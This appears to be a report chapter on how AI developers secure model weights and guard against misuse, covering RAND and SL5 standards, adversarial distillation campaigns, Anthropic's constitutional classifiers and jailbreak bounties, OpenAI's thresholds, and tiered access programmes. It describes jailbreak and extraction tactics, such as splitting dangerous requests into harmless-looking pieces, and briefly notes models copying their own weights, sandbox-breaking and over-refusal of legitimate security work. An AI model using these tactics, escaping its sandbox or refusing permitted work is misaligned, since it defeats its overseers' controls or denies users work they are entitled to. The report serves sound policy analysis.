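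*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first revision of a standard for SL5, takes the model offline instead. It defines SL5 as "a security posture for AI systems" that could plausibly thwart the strongest states' top-priority operations. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the draft, dated March 2026 and posted in May, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Their main example is a company close to fully automating AI research, which would get more value from running its best model internally than from selling access to it. That would make it easier for the company to disconnect the model from the internet.

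The standard therefore describes a network with no outside connections. Within it, the systems that need direct access to the weights sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only software that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on bandwidth should keep the weights in even if every other measure fails. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether companies could still train one model across several distant sites.

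The standard also restricts access more tightly than RAND's benchmark does. It sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and even they may not work there alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough by itself and suggest that governments may have to help.

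The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips. It requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer they are installed in. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers generally don't design their security features to withstand physical attack. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In an essay for the US think tank IFP, people who worked on the 2024 RAND report propose a national effort towards the same level.

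The standard also covers more than RAND's scale does, including research, software, and a model's inputs and outputs. It addresses integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. It treats a model that might copy its own weights out as a form of insider threat, but the first revision has no measures specifically for this. Like NIST's planned overlays for AI, the standard builds on the SP 800-53 catalogue, so companies that already follow the catalogue can see what is new.

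Disconnecting the model only partly answers RAND's doubt. It could protect a model that a company keeps for itself, but it leaves open how the company could sell the same model to the public at SL5.

### Securing ideas as well as weights

A thief who can't get the weights might instead steal the knowledge needed to produce similar ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (July 2026) call this knowledge "algorithmic insights": techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

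A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but gets only that one model. A stolen training method produces nothing until someone with enough chips, data and engineers applies it, but it can then improve every model they train. A criminal gang would probably prefer the weights, while a rival developer might well prefer the method.

Methods are also much harder to guard than weights, because an employee can reveal an important idea in conversation but can't memorize terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the 2024 report, but they added six specific to insights, including risks from former employees and people reading a researcher's screen. The experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence, and rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs because these depend on the defender's mistakes.

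The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same attacker classes and rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, employees informally share sensitive work only with the relevant teams. ISL3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists and non-disclosure agreements. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts foreign travel and remote work and reviews what employees post on social media.

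These restrictions could do more harm than the equivalent ones for weights because they affect how researchers talk to each other. If good researchers leave over them, a company might lose more than it protects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to the company, which could reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only at ISL2. They do not settle whether society benefits from secrecy about general improvements, which they consider highly contested.

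### Where companies stand

Some companies have tied their plans to RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security roughly in line with particular RAND levels, starting at SL2, as a model crosses more dangerous capability thresholds. Anthropic's security standard instead describes the kinds of attackers it should stop. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, and their contributions do not commit their employers to anything.

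A recommended level also doesn't show what a company has achieved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already use the measures at the lower levels, but outsiders can't be much more certain than that. Companies have good reason to keep the details secret, because a full account of their defences would help an attacker. They also have an interest in rating their own security generously, and the benchmarks are loose enough to allow it. For example, two companies could both claim the four independent layers of SL4 while meaning quite different things by "independent".

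RAND's benchmarks include some checks. SL2 requires outside reviews, and at SL4 testers repeatedly try to extract the weights. A successful attempt would be hard for the company to explain away, though it could still decide not to publish the result. In a separate study of compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, RAND identifies four elements that a working regime needs: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The security levels could serve as the requirements. Verification and enforcement are still up to the companies, except where the law now provides them.

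### Copying without theft

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. They sign up as a customer, send the model a very large number of requests, and train their own model on the replies. Developers commonly use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. It is adversarial when the original model's developer has not authorised it. The US think tank CNAS (2026) lists adversarial distillation and industrial espionage as separate ways for AI developers to catch up.

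A distilled copy is usually imperfect, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it can reproduce the model's core capabilities without its safety measures. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, and SL3 limits how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials. That limit is much less effective against someone with thousands of accounts. Most of the other measures help very little against distillation. Physically guarding the weights, for example, does not stop a customer from querying the model.

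In July 2026 OpenAI found a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. This record is valuable for training because it can reveal information left out of the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators did not break the company's encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that over 4,000 users made 16,000 extraction requests at the peak on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI did not publish how many succeeded. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that had denied in July building its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

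Anthropic reported similar activity and said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. In October 2026 anonymous sources claimed that these defences had pushed Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, towards OpenAI's models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody had published server logs or training data to support the claim. If the claim is true, one company's defences may shift some of the copying to competitors that are easier to copy.

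OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes improvements to the company's safeguards. In an internal test, attacks that tried to recover protected reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* explains that the attacks were automated, came from six attacking models, and adapted to the target model's responses.

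The drop is very large, but OpenAI designed the safeguards, chose the attacks and ran the test itself. Real attackers may find methods that its six models did not. The test does not establish that 0.2% is the success rate per request, but if it were, 16,000 requests would still produce about 32 successes, compared with more than 8,000 at the old rate.

The test also measured only the recovery of hidden reasoning. A competitor can still distill a model by training on its ordinary answers, and OpenAI's own research suggests that this would often work quite well. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the exact reasoning and one with the summaries that ordinary users see. The copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, OKDIARIO reports, it stayed ahead only at the largest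 computing budget tested, and the copy trained on summaries did better at smaller budgets.

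## Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards: protection that rises with capability

RAND's levels rise with the strength of the thief a developer wants to stop. Anthropic ties its levels to what a model can do, so a more dangerous model gets stronger protection. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy pairs capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic also originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

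Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 includes a deployment standard meant to make the model hard to misuse and a security standard meant to make its weights hard to steal.

### A precautionary decision

A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. However, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tests that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached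 the threshold, so it applied the protections and continued testing.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was well below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on some of the biological tests, and Anthropic decided, before it had results for its next most advanced model, to give that model the stronger protections even if it had not shown that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to find faults that would take time to fix. It left open a return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 because its improvements were more modest.

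A rule of the form "if the model can do this, add these protections" only works if someone can tell whether the model has the capability. Anthropic found that determining this takes longer as models approach a threshold. If the company had waited for a clear answer, it would have had to delay the release or put out a possibly dangerous model under the weaker protections.

### Classifiers trained from a written list

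Anthropic focused the deployment standard on universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably get past a system's safeguards for many different questions. The experts it consulted thought that a model would add to the risk mostly by helping with long, difficult processes over many conversations, and a universal jailbreak could give an attacker that kind of help for months. Anthropic did not design the standard to keep every dangerous fact from users, and a trick that works once gives an attacker only one answer. Some jailbreaks also make the model noticeably less capable, and Anthropic considers those unlikely to help an attacker much.

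The main protection is a set of classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but come close to the dangerous subjects. A language model then generated example requests and answers for each group, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on these examples. The third group is important because a classifier trained only on questions about weapons and cooking might block legitimate questions from microbiologists. Anthropic can change what the classifiers block by editing the constitution and training them on newly generated examples.

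The classifiers work in real time, so one that detects prohibited content in an answer can stop the model partway through. A request that looks innocent can therefore pass the input check and still have its answer cut off. The threshold covers all four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers initially dealt only with biological ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports the research behind this design. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version, nobody found a universal jailbreak that made it answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Part of the grading compared each answer with a list of topics that a comprehensive reply would contain, and counted the answer as sufficient only if it covered a minimum number of them. This is a sensible measure for the threat Anthropic describes, because a vague or partial answer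 would not get someone through a long technical process. However, some harmful information could still have got out without any attack counting as a universal jailbreak.

The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%, a large expense for a company with millions of users. Anthropic reported that by the release of Claude Opus 4, it had significantly reduced false alarms and the added computing was moderate.

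*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that costs much less to run. A light classifier screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Suppose the expensive classifier adds 40% to the cost of an exchange and the light one adds 1%. If the light one sends on 5% of exchanges, the average added cost is 1% plus 5% of 40%, or 3%. But the expensive classifier never sees an attack that the light one misses.

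The new system also evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. An attacker can split a dangerous request into pieces that look harmless separately, so a classifier that checks only the answer may miss what the answer is for. Part of the screening uses probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity as input. They add little computation because the model has to produce that activity anyway.

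Cunningham and colleagues report that their new classifiers use one-fortieth of the computation of their baseline, a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. The baseline is not the 2025 system, so the figure does not show how much less computation the new classifiers use than the old ones. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 at a rate of 0.38%. Most of these would presumably be false alarms, since very few people are trying to build a weapon, and they would mainly affect biologists and their students.

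Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of it, so the evidence does not come only from Anthropic's staff.

### Finding and fixing jailbreaks

Anthropic expected some attacks to get past its real-time classifiers, so it also uses offline monitoring, in which other classifiers review conversations afterwards. These can be larger and slower because no user is waiting for them, so they catch more. They can't stop an answer the user has already received, but they show how often the real-time classifiers miss attacks and how often they block something harmless.

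The company also runs a bug bounty, which pays people to find universal jailbreaks. Before the launch, it ran a bounty with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes, in which the new classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. The bounty and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had found remedies for them. The reward gives people a reason to report jailbreaks they might otherwise sell. Anthropic also has outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that people sell anyway.

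Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks. In one method, a language model writes many variations on the attack, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them. This works well against attacks similar to the original but less well against others. An attacker with a new kind of jailbreak could therefore have some time to use it before Anthropic updates the classifiers. The standard allows this as long as that time is too short to meaningfully increase the attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe.

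Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some blocking if their work requires it. Anthropic checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy, and it continues to monitor the account.

By October 2026 the company was relying less on people to find jailbreaks. Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated attack system and met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined findings of its hundreds of bounty participants. It compared the two using bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, but the shift toward automation is plausible, since an automated attacker can keep working on every new version of the classifiers.

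None of this helps with traffic that the classifiers never screen. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had left its biological weapons classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The figure counts unfiltered exchanges, not dangerous ones, and contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. Still, testing the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because they weren't faulty and the problem could only be found by checking where they were running.

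### Slowing a thief down

The security standard covers theft of the weights by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees. It also covers state-sponsored attackers who use broad methods against many targets at once. It leaves out states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded them because it expected the model to add little to what they could already do, and it planned to confirm this with further testing.

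The standard also does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders more generally, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent despite the shared number.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. One is two-party control, which requires an employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval when making the request. The access then expires. This hinders the insiders whom the standard does not officially cover, though it would not stop two who worked together. It would also probably keep an outsider who takes over one employee's account from reaching the weights.

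Another control, allowlisting, lets company computers run only software that Anthropic has approved. This blocks new malware that ordinary antivirus software can miss because it looks for known malicious programs. For sensitive code, Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes and additional review for some of them. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves engineers' time but gives the model a role in guarding the system that holds its own weights.

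The most unusual control is a limit on the rate of outgoing data, similar to the cap RAND recommends at SL4. A thief copying one terabyte of weights would need about 11.6 days if the limit were one megabyte a second, but under three hours if it were 100 megabytes a second. The limit also has to apply to all the routes out combined, because a thief using ten routes at one megabyte a second each would need only about 28 hours.

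These numbers are invented, and Anthropic has not published its real ones. In May 2025 it called its limits on outbound data preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the model weights before someone noticed. Setting up the limits had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect an attack. It may eventually have to move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

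Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require between 5% and 10% of its employees to work on security, and the actual share was 5.2%. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the controls and suggested improvements. The company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", the cases in which a control exists but does not apply to someone. Attackers often get in through these cases, and a count of controls does not show how many there are.

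### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in a similar way but has two thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of danger. Version 2, from April 2025, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

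| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
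| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's High threshold for biological capability is close to Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3. OpenAI requires security controls for a model that reaches it, and safeguards against misuse before any external release. A model that reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement needs only security controls, presumably because the danger comes from faster research at OpenAI and not from customers.

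At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous to the company training it. Version 2 did not specify these safeguards, but it committed OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

Critics saw this as a weakness. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Fortune (2025) pointed to a clause under which the company might release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. The case for the clause is that holding back adds little safety once the same capability is available elsewhere,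 but a developer that relies on it makes its own safety standard depend on its least careful competitor.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, when it concluded that its model Astra might have reached the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Work on Astra continued where it met new security requirements, but a significant amount stayed paused until it could meet them. This was less than a complete halt, although OpenAI did not formally designate Astra as Critical until 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced the decision. Like Anthropic the year before, OpenAI had tightened its protections because it suspected, but was not yet sure, that a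 model had passed a threshold.

OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework, which dated mostly from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company planned to combine monitoring, security and work on the model's own behaviour across training and deployment. At the end of September it was still developing a way to formalise safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

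On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond an agreed level, and the first level would depend on whether they could still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies could probably compare perplexity more easily than the results of a weapons test. But perplexity measures general ability, so a threshold based on it would not show whether a model had become good at a particular subject, such as biology.

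### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its policy and removed the commitment to stop developing models if they outpaced its safety measures. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), it argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic also acknowledged that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

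The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on disclosure. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of the company's goals, and regular Risk Reports with provisions for external review. The automated attack system was one of the roadmap goals, and the contractor gap came to light in a Risk Report. These disclosures have had some value, including when they embarrassed the company, but reporting a risk does not oblige Anthropic to address it.

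The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of complaints about Anthropic because it dropped the promise to slow or stop when the company could not provide enough assurance about risks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, responded in October 2026 with a list of decisions Anthropic had made, including strict filtering of biological content, the delayed release of the model Mythos, and support for a California safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

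Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't replace the pledge. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, which is when a company without one is most likely to continue. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable for a single developer, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them pauses. But the old pledge was weaker than it sounded, since Anthropic wrote the policy and could revise it at any time. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 even though it had competitors too, and later cited the cost of that pause as a reason for common standards.

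Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, reaching version 3.3 in May 2026. Its list of versions offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, in which it dropped the pledge.

The ASLs now take up only an appendix, and Anthropic organises its current assessments around particular threats. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It also argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions, and includes Claude's review of that argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

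Anthropic may next cross its threshold for AI research. In an amended share prospectus, the company warned that it could soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, an Arabic news report. It had not classed any current model as past the threshold, but it admitted that it had previously recognised a large acceleration only after it happened. Late recognition is a serious problem for any system of thresholds, because the protections are supposed to be ready before a threshold is crossed.

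### How independent reviewers grade the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of this kind that twelve AI companies had published by then. They did this for the non-profit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

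Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are low, but the graders accept that a young field may naturally fall short of industries with decades of practice. The companies' failure to adopt each other's best practices is harder to excuse. A company that did so on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the best existing practices would together score 75% and the median was 20%.

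The graders mainly complain that the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or act "as appropriate", and often don't specify who makes the final decision. Many promise to develop safeguards later, as OpenAI did for Critical capabilities, instead of describing them in advance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also criticise companies that measure their own risk relative to competitors, because this could lower standards across the industry.

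The frameworks focus on dangers companies already know about, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for new ones. Measures against losing control of a model were mostly plans for research. Independent oversight was also rare. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic gave a detailed description of anything like a dedicated risk executive.

Some commitments had also weakened between versions without a clear justification, even before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A new grading could raise or lower the company's score, since version 3 removed a firm commitment but expanded reporting and external review.

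The scores are also a limited guide to safety. The graders assessed whether the documents contained a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A company with a modest framework might protect its models very well. The top-scoring company ran 133 million exchanges without the filter that its safeguards against biological weapons depended on. Reading its framework would not have revealed this.

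## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: different access for different users

Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers apply much the same rules to nearly every customer, with exemptions for some vetted organisations. In 2026 such exemptions became central to how Anthropic and OpenAI released their most capable models. A defender and a criminal may send a model exactly the same request to find a flaw in a program. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them, so the companies began to give more weight to who was asking.

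An older way to limit access is staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps and watches for misuse between them. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it worried people would use the full version to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026 the companies instead gave different users different versions at the same time, and kept the weights on their own servers so they could tighten access again.

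### One model under two names

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government to secure important software. The company said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, far less time than many organisations take to install a fix.

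Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that by June 2026 Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries. On 9 June Anthropic released its next model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, initially through Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas. They cost the same, so nobody could get the less restricted version by paying more.

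When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. A customer whose harmless request looks dangerous therefore gets a worse answer instead of none. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, so a security engineer probably triggers the safeguards much more often than a novelist.

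Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models. According to VKTR, a technology news site, the records should help the company detect complex attacks, including jailbreaks spread over several requests, and reduce false alarms. Anthropic said it would not train models on this data. A hospital or bank with strict rules on customer data might still have to use a different model.

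### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the order as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

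The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Anthropic's access rules separated vetted organisations from the public, so they were no help in applying an order based on nationality. Mythos 5 came back first, for a group of US organisations with separate government approval. Some users therefore had access to the version with fewer safeguards while the public version was still unavailable, presumably because Anthropic and the government knew who those users were.

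The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, notes that Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. This change, made out of concern about a few attackers, left the model slightly less useful to ordinary programmers.

Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2 still blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. Anthropic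 says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks doesn't establish that, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. With Claude Security, Anthropic relies more on limiting the task than on vetting the user.

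### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak programme

OpenAI began giving security specialists more access in December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense* describes how verified experts could use GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, with looser filters than the public version. By August 2026 this had grown into Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, for example to prove that a flaw is real.

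The two tiers exist partly because a model can refuse a request even when no classifier blocks it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of this on advanced requests, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. Turning off the outside filters made almost no difference because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse. The company therefore trained a separate model for Red customers, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. An earlier specialised model completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

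OpenAI began a limited rollout of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. Some cybersecurity customers got it first and other paying customers were to follow, but Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan would not get it. The public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but would not write exploits. At first, even approved Daybreak customers could not use GPT-6 Astra to write exploits, according to Fortune (2026).

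Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher risk. The company admitted that these safeguards would hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted. It planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced work first, then extend access through Daybreak Blue.

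That extension had not happened by late November. Under OpenAI's rules for the programme, Blue users received Astra with the same safeguards as the public version, and only Red users received the less restrictive version. The company said it was still working on access for Blue. The table shows access after the release of GPT-6.2.

| Access | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Specialised cybersecurity models |
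|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is the most restricted of these models. OpenAI rated it Critical and at first gave it only to selected Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity.

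### What changed with GPT-6.2

Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model for everyday work, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both reached the Critical level. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol reached 50.5%, so this level of ability was no longer confined to OpenAI's most expensive model.

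OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on riskier requests. This made both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the cybersecurity work that OpenAI allows, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Blue users must also choose between the newer model and looser safeguards, because GPT-6 Sol refuses them less than it refuses the public, while GPT-6.2 Sol has the same safeguards for them as for everyone else.

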